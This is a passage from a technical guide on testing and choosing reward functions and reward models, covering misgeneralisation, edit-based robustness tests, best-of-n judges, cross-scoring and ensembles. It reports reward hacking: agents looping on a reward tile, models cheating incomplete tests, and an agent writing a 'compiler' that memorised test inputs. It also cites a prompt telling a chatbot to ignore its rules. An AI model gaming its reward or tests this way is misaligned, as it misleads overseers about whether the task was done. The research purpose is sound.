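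The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second, and in the third the agent collected keys to open chests. Policies trained on a fixed mixture of levels pursued the proxy unless about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals, or about 1% in the dish world. The regret-based methods needed fewer such levels in most cases. The most advanced one edited promising levels to make similar ones, and was given the best possible return for each level. It produced the intended behaviour in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

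The exceptions matter because no designer of a realistic task will know the best possible return in every level. The practical versions estimate it from the best return the agent has achieved there so far. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance, so the estimates of regret were too low. As a result, the editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training on a fixed mixture. The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were so rare that the search hardly ever found one. Editing could help even when there were no such levels at first, but only if the edits could create them.

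All of this assumes a reward that is correct in the unusual levels, which is exactly what a designer with two tied candidates doesn't have. If the designer trained on the corner reward in this way, the result would be a policy that goes to the corner very reliably. Searching for high regret is a good way to find tests, but the designer still has to decide which behaviour is right. (Designers can also use minimax regret to pick among rewards, which is a different use of the idea.)

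### Learned rewards that depend on the wrong cue

A reward learned by a neural network may depend on features nobody thought to list. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained such a reward on a small grid where a goal block appeared in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. Since the agent hides the block by standing on it, the network learned the shortcut of outputting 1 when no block was visible and 0 when one was. The researchers confirmed this by deleting the block from handmade inputs, and the network output close to 1 even though the agent had not reached the goal.

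Policies trained on this reward in a grid with a block in both corners did almost exactly as well as policies trained there on the true reward, even though at least one block is always visible in that grid. The learned reward's outputs changed to about 0 when the agent reached a block and slightly below 0 otherwise. The policies presumably still did well because reaching a block gave the highest reward. To make the learned reward fail, Michaud and colleagues had to imagine a more unusual environment, where an object removes every block when the agent touches it. The learned reward would lead the agent straight to that object.

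They found something similar in two Atari games. In Seaquest, the reward network relied mostly on the score display, while in Breakout it relied on the ball, as one would hope. This table compares policies trained on the true and learned rewards by their true return:

| Game | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest with score display | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
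| Seaquest without it | 934 | 540 | 58% |
| Breakout with score display | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout without it | 259 | 90 | 35% |

Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but relative to the true reward it did no worse than before, and no worse than the Breakout reward, which relied on a sensible cue. The researchers report no spread for these figures, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a reward that depends on the wrong cue should be tested rather than rejected outright. The test should measure how a policy behaves after training on that reward in the new environment.

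### Finding out whether the policy or the reward is at fault

A policy that fails in a new environment may have learned the wrong goal from a good reward, or it may be doing what a bad reward favours. To find out which, the designer can train a fresh policy on the same reward in the new environment, then compare the task scores of the old and new policies there.

| Old policy | Retrained policy | Likely explanation |
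|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | No fault found |
| Fails | Succeeds | The old policy misgeneralised |
| Fails | Fails | Suspect the reward |
| Succeeds | Fails | Suspect the reward, which the old policy never learned to exploit |

This test can break a perfect tie that testing the old policies cannot. In the original coin room, the two rewards can produce the same policy, with identical weights. If that policy ignores a coin in a side corner, its failure is not evidence against either reward. After retraining in rooms with randomly placed coins, the coin reward produces a policy that fetches the coin, and the corner reward produces one that still goes to the corner. In CoinRun, agents trained with randomly placed coins learned to get the coin using the same reward as the agent that ran past it, which shows that the reward was correct.

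If both policies fail, the retraining itself may have gone wrong. As in the earlier check for failed training, the designer can compare each retrained policy's return with that of a trajectory known to be good.

The game Boat Race shows why this comparison is worth making. The agent is meant to complete laps of a small track, and it collects reward by entering arrow tiles in the right direction. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with up to 14 billion parameters on this reward. The models learned to step on and off a single tile, which earned about 22, while their score for completing laps stayed near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. But a larger model that completed laps without any training on the game earned only about 24, with a lap score of 48. Two extra points give the agent very little reason to complete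 laps, so the reward itself seems to be much of the problem.

### Stronger agents

Changing the agent can separate two rewards, as changing the environment can, because a stronger agent may find behaviour that a weaker one never reached. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game, then measured each policy by the true reward. With five of the nine, larger networks did worse by the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

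In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted a short average commute but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the far more numerous cars on the highway moved faster, but it left the people on the ramp stuck. A designer who had tested only small networks would have had little reason to prefer one reward to the other. In most of the simulations, the flawed and true rewards were still positively correlated even after training, so a positive correlation doesn't guarantee that two rewards will favor the same behavior.

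A stronger agent doesn't always expose a flaw in the reward. In the Atari game, when a plane was rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger networks also got higher game scores. But another reward for the same game, which penalised jerky movement too little, diverged from the true reward with longer training. It therefore makes sense to vary training time as well as network size. Pan and colleagues also tested the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, which are worth varying too.

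Results from more recent work with language models are mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them using an incomplete set of tests that the models could cheat. The pass rate on those tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, a drop that a developer who stopped training at step 100 would not have seen.

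The timing depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In *SimHack*'s (2026) coding experiments, the same starting model began to exploit its reward at very different points under different recipes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in the tasks much more often than the related model DeepSeek-V3.

The evidence on model size is less consistent. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of the eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward without first being primed to do so. After supervised training primed the others, sustained exploitation appeared mainly in larger models, but one model with 8 billion parameters hardly exploited the reward. Çağatan and Zhao found that size helped in a game where a shortcut is punished only when a supervisor is present. Two of three runs with 7 billion parameters reached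 an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden safety score of about 10. With 14 billion parameters, the scores were about 40 and 25. The larger model was therefore safer, although the gap between its observed reward and its safety score remained.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests that check each feature separately, then ran hidden tests that combine the same features. For example, a database program might handle joining and grouping in separate queries but fail when one query needs both. All the models came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues.

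This is a good design for a discriminating test, but the gap doesn't measure only reward hacking. One agent was clearly hacking when it wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. But a weaker model may fail the hidden tests without hacking, because it can't make the features work together. The agents were also searching for good programs, not learning from a reward, so the result doesn't show what further training would do to them.

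A stronger agent can make matters better or worse, so the designer should repeat the comparison with the agent that will be deployed, or the closest one the budget allows, and train it for at least as long. If the stronger agent earns a higher return under both rewards but a higher task score under only one, the designer should choose that one.

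## Testing reward models before training on them

Training a large language model against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, but scoring a response takes little, so designers can begin with tests that need only scores. They can edit responses and check that the scores change when they should, and they can use each reward model to select among responses generated by the policy.

### Two pass rates for edited responses

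A paraphrase, a new layout or a different order for independent steps shouldn't change which of two responses ranks higher. An inserted error or a reversed conclusion should lower the score of the response that contains it. Each kind of edit gives a pass rate:

- the *stability rate* is the share of correctly ranked pairs that a reward model still ranks correctly after a harmless edit;
- the *detection rate* is the share of good responses that it scores above a copy with an error added.

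Suppose two reward models each rank 80 of 100 pairs of maths answers correctly. The *checking model* follows the working but makes mistakes on hard problems. The *length model* gives one point per word, and it does well only because the right answer happens to be longer in 80 of the pairs. The designer pads each wrong answer with sentences that repeat the question, until it is longer than the right one. The designer also copies each right answer and changes one digit of the result. The scores might come out like this:

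| Reward model | Accuracy | Stability rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking model | 80% | 76 of 80 (95%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Length model | 80% | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |

The length model scores zero on stability because padding reverses every ranking it had right, and zero on detection because changing a digit doesn't change the word count. If the designer had only renamed variables, the model's stability rate would have been 100%, so harmless edits have to target a cue that the designer suspects the model is using. The detection rate matters too, because a reward model that ignores content can be very stable.

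A reward model can also pass a ranking test even when an edit greatly changes the gap between two responses' scores. *DynaCF* (2026) measures that change as well as whether the order reverses. If a paraphrase shrinks the gap from 3 to 0.2, the ranking stays the same. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the implied probability that people prefer the better response falls from 95% to 55%, so training on that pair would get a much weaker signal.

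### reWordBench

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 harmless edits to pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of preference accuracy. They usually edited both responses in the same way, so that any loss of style would affect both equally. They tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three language models that name the better response. This table gives the accuracy of two of them before and after five of the edits:

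| Edit | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Substitute random letters | 91% → 85% | 88% → 78% |
| Swap the answer formats in maths pairs | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
| Add comments calling right code bad and wrong code good | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |
| Wrap an unsafe request in a prompt that tells a chatbot to ignore its rules | 91% → 90% | 87% → 32% |

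In every maths pair in RewardBench, the right answer is in a box and the wrong one follows the heading "Answer", so a reward model can do well by favouring boxed answers. In the maths row, the two models were one point apart before the researchers swapped the formats and 22 points apart afterwards.

However, neither model is better on every edit. InternLM2 handled the swapped formats but failed badly on two of the four rule-breaking prompts. A designer has to decide which edits resemble what the policy will write and what users will ask. Of the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate before the edits no longer ranked first on 18 of the 28.

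A rise in accuracy after a meaningless edit is also a warning sign. One model's accuracy on code rose from 70% to 91% when the researchers added the comment "bad" to every line of both programs. Overall accuracy can stay level while many individual rankings change, some becoming correct and others incorrect, so the stability rate is more informative than the change in accuracy.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. On difficult chat questions, it was less accurate than an ordinary reward model on the original pairs (66.4% against 70.6%) but more accurate on the edited pairs (57.7% against 54.1%). When each reward model was used to pick the best of 64 responses, either as final outputs or as training data, a language model judged the new model's results better more often than the ordinary model's, in up to 59% of cases. This is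 some evidence that stability helps in practice, but the judge was the same model that wrote the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured its own style.

### Reward models that grade reasoning steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, not just the result. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on 4,687 solutions to maths problems, about half of which contained a deliberate error. It edited the solutions in three ways that should not affect their correctness: inserting steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that do not depend on each other, and adding phrases such as "clearly".

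They measured two kinds of damage: *score inflation*, the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10%, and the drop in correlation between score and correctness. An edit that raises every score equally causes inflation without weakening the correlation. Random changes up and down can weaken the correlation even if the average score doesn't rise.

| Process reward model | Correlation before | Loss from restating | Loss from reordering | Inflated by restating | Inflated by reordering |
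|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 48% | 22% |
| Skywork-o1 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 12% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 39% | 15% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 22% | 33% |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 2% | 1% |

Skywork-o1 and DeepSeek-Math were nearly tied before the edits, but restating steps inflated far more of DeepSeek-Math's scores than of Skywork-o1's, which would matter if the policy tends to pad its solutions. Adding confident phrases barely changed any model's correlation. RLHFlow looks the most robust only because its scores had almost no relation to correctness before the edits, so stability is useful for choosing a reward model only when considered together with accuracy.

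Some of the inflation comes from how Shihab and colleagues combined the step scores, which was to average them. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, then inserting $m$ steps with an average of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ changes its score by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\right)$$

if the original steps keep their scores. Take a faulty solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. Two restatements that score 0.9 each raise the average to 0.7. The lowest score is still 0.2, so a designer who used the minimum would see no inflation. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, did use the minimum for the same Qwen model, and found that adding or removing redundant language moved most scores by less than 0.1. The two papers used different edits and thresholds, but the way of combining steps is clearly part of what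 a designer is choosing.

These tests can raise false alarms when an edit breaks a solution's reasoning, because a reward model should then lower its score. Three people checked 500 of the edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reorderings had broken the reasoning, compared with 3.6% of the restatements and 1.1% of the confident phrases. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid edits they found but excluded only 313 of the original 5,000 solutions for any reason, so some broken reorderings probably remain in the results.

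Automatic filters for edited solutions also raise false alarms. Shihab and colleagues tried three filters for Math-Shepherd, and the best one used the lower of Math-Shepherd's score and a language model's score. It caught 34% of reordered solutions and wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary ones, so among 1,000 solutions of which 100 had been reordered, it would catch 34 and wrongly flag 54. Using the edits to choose a better reward model makes more sense than relying on a filter like this to protect a weak one.

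### Ranking across prompts and within a prompt

Both best-of-*n* sampling and training compare responses to the same prompt. A reward model can agree well with human scores over a whole dataset and still be bad at this, because some prompts get better responses than others. In this example, two reward models score three responses to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | True quality | Scores from model A | Scores from model B |
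|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 7, 3 |
| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 8, 6, 5 |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 1 |

Both models have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality over the nine responses. But model A picks the worst response to every prompt, and model B picks the best. Model A gets its high correlation entirely from scoring responses to easy prompts above responses to hard ones.

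*Recovery* measures the quality of the choices directly:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of chosen responses} - \text{quality of random choices}}{\text{quality of best responses} - \text{quality of random choices}}$$

Random choices here average 5 in quality, and perfect choices average 6. Model B's recovery is 100%. Model A's choices average 4, so its recovery is −100%.

### Language models as judges in best-of-n sampling

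*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this problem. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average. GPT-5 chose the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its recovery was 21%.

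Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so a judge could get a fairly high overall correlation without being able to tell good responses from slightly worse ones. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and 67% of pairs tied. If a judge gives the same score to four responses with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice among them has an expected quality of 0.74.

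Asking the judge to compare two responses directly can help. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four responses to each of 100 prompts, its recovery was 12%, compared with 26% when it scored each response separately. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons in a similar test on 40 prompts. A designer should therefore test a judge with the same number of responses and method it will use later.

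The test responses should also be about as similar to each other as they will be in use. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad response to each prompt's set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although it was no better at telling the original four responses apart.

The overall correlation is still useful for a rough comparison. Landesberg tested five judges on the same 500 prompts, and ranking them by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by recovery, from GPT-5.2 (0.87 correlation, 69% recovery) down to Llama 3.3 70B (0.31 and 19%). The overall correlation can identify a much better judge, but it makes all of them look better at choosing than they are, and when two judges tie on it, there is little indication of which will choose better.

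Accuracy on pairs from the same prompt removes the effect of easy and hard prompts, but it can overstate how well a reward model picks the best response. In *RMGAP* (2026), a leading reward model ranked 70% of pairs correctly, but even the strongest model found the best of four responses only 49% of the time. If each comparison were independent and 70% accurate, the best response would beat all three others only 34% of the time. In *Reward Engine* (2026), a reward for AI agents avoided reversing the reference order in 82% of pairs on one benchmark and 81% on another, but its recovery was 26% and 39%. The pairwise figures count ties as agreement and include pairs of mediocre responses that nobody would choose.

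Most of Landesberg's responses came from several policies, while best-of-*n* sampling normally uses one. In a small trial with four responses from the same policy, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because the trial had only 24 prompts, but it suggests that responses from a single policy may be a harder test.

### Better choices with a lower benchmark score

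Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, built reward models for text about images. Each is a small scoring layer on top of a vision-language model whose weights stay fixed. They trained the layer to score a caption from the web above an edited copy in which, for example, a red fence has become blue.

Two reward models trained on different quarters of these edits scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of one benchmark. On a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, they scored 72.0% and 78.4% on pairs that test for invented details, and 63.4% and 56.8% on reasoning. The gap on invented details is hard to explain by chance with 749 pairs, but the gap on reasoning could be chance with only 317. Looking at the categories separately would give a designer who cares about invented details a reason to prefer the second model.

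Higher benchmark accuracy did not reliably lead to better choices. Li and colleagues compared two reward models, one built on a base model with 2 billion parameters and the other on one with 8 billion. The larger was slightly more accurate on VL-RewardBench (68.2% against 66.9%). Each reward model picked one of 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about images. When a policy with 8 billion parameters wrote the answers, the smaller reward model picked correctly more often (77.6% against 74.0%). When a policy with 2 billion parameters wrote them, the larger reward model did better (76.2% against 74.2%). Which reward model is better may therefore depend on the policy.

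The researchers then retrained the smaller kind of reward model on 3,462 pairs of the policies' own outputs, each with one output that an automatic checker had marked right and one it had marked wrong. This table gives average results over two sets of images and two policies:

| Method of choosing a caption | Captions that mention an object not in the image | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
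| No reward model, one standard caption | 37.1% | – |
| Best of 16 by the larger edit-trained model | 39.7% | 68.2% |
| Best of 16 by the retrained model | 32.1% | 61.5% |
| Best possible choice from the 16 | 7.7% | – |

The retrained model scored lowest on the benchmark but was the best at choosing captions. Li and colleagues explain that the benchmark compares other models' responses, while the retraining pairs compare this policy's successes with its failures. Best-of-*n* sampling also requires distinguishing this policy's better responses from its worse ones.

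The improvement is real but narrow. The same checker supplied the training labels and the final measure, so the result shows that the captions mention fewer objects that aren't in the image, not that they are more accurate or informative in general. The rate still fell by 4.1 points when the researchers left one set of images out of training and tested on it. But the retrained model achieved only about a sixth of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

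Retraining may not have to lower a reward model's benchmark score. An edit-trained model with a 4-billion-parameter base scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench after similar retraining, up from 68.0%. The designer should look at the choices a candidate makes rather than reject it for a lower benchmark score or treat a lower score as a good sign.

### Whether artificial edits resemble real mistakes

One objection to edit tests is that a policy under training will not make the mistakes that a researcher inserts. Li and colleagues found evidence for this. They added copies with a single planted error to the sets of 16 captions, and every scorer they tested ranked the original above its copy at least 93% of the time. But the edit-trained models could not pick out the more truthful captions among the 16 real ones. Recognising that an edited caption is worse than its original is easier than comparing two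 captions that differ in many ways.

A scorer can also pass by detecting that someone has edited the text. Li and colleagues tested this with edits that kept the caption true. One scorer, which measured only how probable the text was, still ranked the original higher 91% of the time. The designer should therefore pair every damaging edit with a harmless one of the same kind, and count a detection only if the damaging edit lowers the score more than the harmless one does.

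Rewriting by a language model creates a similar problem, because the rewrite may fix typos as well as make the intended change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose a negative tone changes a text's score by −0.2, but the rewrite also fixes typos, which adds 0.5. Comparing the original with its negative rewrite gives +0.3, which has the wrong sign. If the language model then rewrites the negative version to be positive again, both rewrites have clean spelling, and the negative one scores 0.2 lower, which is the true effect. The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and that they simply add to the score.

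Editing the policy's own responses brings the test closer to training. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), researchers took 100 correct responses in each of four domains from a policy during training. They used a fixed rule to make one small change to each response, such as turning "equals" into "does not equal" in a program, and a checker confirmed that the result was wrong. The correct version got the higher reward in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons. The errors are artificial, though the responses are realistic.

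It is better to test reward models on mistakes that the policy actually makes. The designer can sample several responses to each prompt, have each reward model pick the best one, and ask people or an automatic checker to judge only the cases where the picks differ. If the models agree on 380 of 500 prompts, 120 pairs are left to judge, and a split of 72 to 48 would be fairly good evidence for the winner (p ≈ 0.04). *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) describes a more selective method, which sends judges the pairs on which two reward models disagree most strongly. This needs fewer judgements and is good at exposing serious faults, but the results may not reflect how the models do on ordinary prompts.

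Samples from the current policy still can't show what a policy will write after training on the reward. Tiwari and colleagues tested two process reward models whose scores stayed almost the same when the style changed. But when they trained a small language model on those scores alone, its rewards rose above 0.9 while it solved fewer than 4% of the problems. They attributed 43% of the rise in reward to style. The policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning with one reward model, and with the other it wrote so little that there was almost nothing to mark wrong.

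## Training against each reward model and comparing the policies

To see what a policy will write after training, a developer can train one on each candidate reward model and compare the results.

### How optimisation causes distribution shift

A reward model is usually most accurate on responses like those it learned from. Training a policy against it makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The policy's outputs therefore drift towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

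Suppose 999 in 1,000 of a policy's responses are ordinary and one is odd, such as a confident answer to a different question. Ordinary responses are worth 1 and odd ones are worth 0. The reward model scores the ordinary ones correctly but gives the odd ones 2. Its average error on this policy's responses is only 0.002, and it misranks about 1 pair in 500. Yet the policy that scores highest under this reward model writes only odd responses, the worst possible result.

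A KL penalty prevents this only if it is strong enough. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, odd responses stay below 0.3% of the output. With $\beta = 0.1$, their probability relative to ordinary responses grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and they make up about 96% of the output.

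An average error below 0.001 would have ruled out this failure. The odd responses can outscore the ordinary ones only if the reward model is off by at least 1 between them, and one response in a thousand is odd. If only one in a million were odd, the average error would have to be below 0.000001 to rule it out.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given environment and a data distribution that covers it, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model to be that accurate and still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalizes drift. This worst-case result doesn't show how often real reward models fail, but it does mean that two candidates with the same low error can lead to very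 different policies.

### Running the comparison

Best-of-*n* sampling is the cheapest place to start, because it optimises against a reward model without any training. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64. Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further, so a short training run can expose faults that best-of-*n* misses. The full procedure is as follows:

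1. Train from the same starting policy on the same prompts with each candidate, using several seeds if the budget allows.
2. Save each policy at several points and have it answer the same held-out prompts.
3. Score every response with every candidate.
4. Put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each reward model's average for the starting policy and dividing by its standard deviation there.
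5. Ask an independent judge to compare the responses with the starting policy's.
6. Plot all the scores against KL divergence, which is the average of $\ln \pi(y|x) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over the trained policy's own responses.
7. Read the responses that get a high score from the policy's own reward model and low scores from the others.

The judge should not share the candidates' training data, or it may miss the same faults, as the A/B tests of GPT-4o did. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly warns about using human approval both to train a reward model and to evaluate the resulting policy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter arrangement. Its four main runs differed only in the model that checked responses against a list of criteria. A panel of three leading models from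 different companies then checked the same responses, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) repeats this kind of double grading every 20 training steps and records the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. Those criteria are a good guide to which responses to read.

A single run per candidate can mislead. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies on two rewards, with three seeds for each, and compared them on a measure called the dependence gap. The gaps were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for the first reward and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for the second. The second reward was far ahead on the second seed but behind on the third, so a comparison using only one seed could have favored either reward.

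Each run should also start with a fresh copy of the policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) shows that a learned reward can fail when reused to train a new policy from scratch. Success with the policy that developed alongside the reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward will work with a new one.

### A table of cross-scores

In this example, a developer has three reward models, A, B and C, with the same preference accuracy. The developer trains one policy on each and scores every policy with all three models. The scores are in standard deviations above the starting policy. The last column gives the share of 300 prompts on which an independent judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's.

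| Policy trained on | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 64% |
| B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 47% |
| C | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 52% |

The diagonal shows how each policy scored under the reward model it was trained against, and it is nearly useless for choosing between reward models. B has the highest score on the diagonal even though its policy is the worst. In the rest of B's row, which shows its policy's scores under A and C, the average is only 0.55.

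C looks best on the cross-scores, with an average of 1.5 from the other two reward models, against 1.45 for A. But the judge barely prefers C's policy to the starting one. The developer reads the responses and finds that C's policy restates every question before answering it, a habit all three reward models overrate. Cross-scoring can't expose an error that all the candidates share, which is why the table needs the last column. With 300 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the win-rate gap between A and C is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. The developer should pick A if a second run gives the same result.

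A low score from another candidate may reflect different preferences rather than reward hacking. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) used one reward model to guide a language model's outputs and another to score them. The two had learned from different people's preferences, and the gains were expected to shrink as those preferences diverged. If A rewards brevity and B rewards detail, each will give the other's policy a low score, and the developer has to decide which quality matters.

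The outside score should decide between reward models. The gap between inside and outside scores helps to explain that score, but the gap will also be small if the policy learns very little from the reward model. *SeekJudge* (2026) used different reward models to train agents to operate computer programs, and also checked every attempt with fixed rules. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate according to the reward model CUAJudge rose 25.0 points more than the pass rate according to the rules. The difference was 4.2 points for SeekJudge and 2.9 for OS-Themis. But the pass rate according to OS-Themis rose by only 7.9 points, so the pass rate according to the rules rose by only about 5.

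### Twenty-five reward models with nearly the same accuracy

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most thorough study of tied reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing a helpful dialogue, and judging whether a news summary is faithful to its article. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, and the 25 dialogue models all had nearly the same accuracy.

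The standard deviation in accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 points in every group. The researchers then had pairs of reward models choose the best of 16 responses. If two models chose at random, they would agree about 6% of the time.

| Task and size | Accuracy | Same choice, same pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
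| Reddit summaries, 770M | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds therefore disagreed more than half the time at every size, although they had learned from the same preference data. (Base models from different developers can differ more, including in the values they express.)

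Some of these disagreements are harmless, since two of the 16 responses may be about equally good. When the 3B models chose the best of 64 summaries, their average score for the chosen summary was 2.88, up from 0.67 for a single sample. The average cross-score from models with other pretraining seeds was 2.35, a gain about 76% as large. For models with the same pretraining seed, the gain was about 89% as large, which makes them a weaker independent check. The gap between the models' own scores and the cross-scores grew with *n*, but roughly in proportion to the gain, and the figure for other seeds was also about 76% with only two samples to choose from.

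Reinforcement learning produced a more serious failure. This table shows how a larger reward model, not used in training, scored dialogue policies trained with 220M reward models. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds, averaged | Five pretraining seeds, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
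| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, policies trained on the three kinds of reward score almost the same. With the weakest penalty, their scores are more than 1.5 points apart, and the policy trained on a single reward model scores far lower than it did at $\beta = 0.3$. A developer who compared candidates only at $\beta = 0.1$ would have missed most of the difference.

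### Ensembles and the errors they share

The last two columns of that table are *ensembles*, which combine the scores of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues combined scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the combined score when the models' scores vary more. These four methods performed similarly, with the mean usually at or near the top. Which models went into the ensemble mattered more. In best-of-64 summarising with 3B reward models, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with an ensemble of models with different pretraining seeds.

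These figures may be too favourable, because the larger reward model used to judge the results was trained on the same preference data. When the researchers used PaLM 2, a general language model, as the judge instead, the ensembles still did better than single models, but there were more signs of reward hacking.

Ensembles didn't help with errors that every member made:

- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and three of its five members. It was about 8% in the preference data, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
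- Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length, and so did the longest passages that they copied from the post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes a factual error less likely but also makes the summary less useful.

Training can move a policy so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The models then agree, so a penalty for disagreement does not catch the error.

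A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. If each of $m$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

If the reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and averaging more can never remove over 50%. Optimisation makes the remaining errors more harmful, because it pushes the policy towards outputs that the averaged reward overrates.

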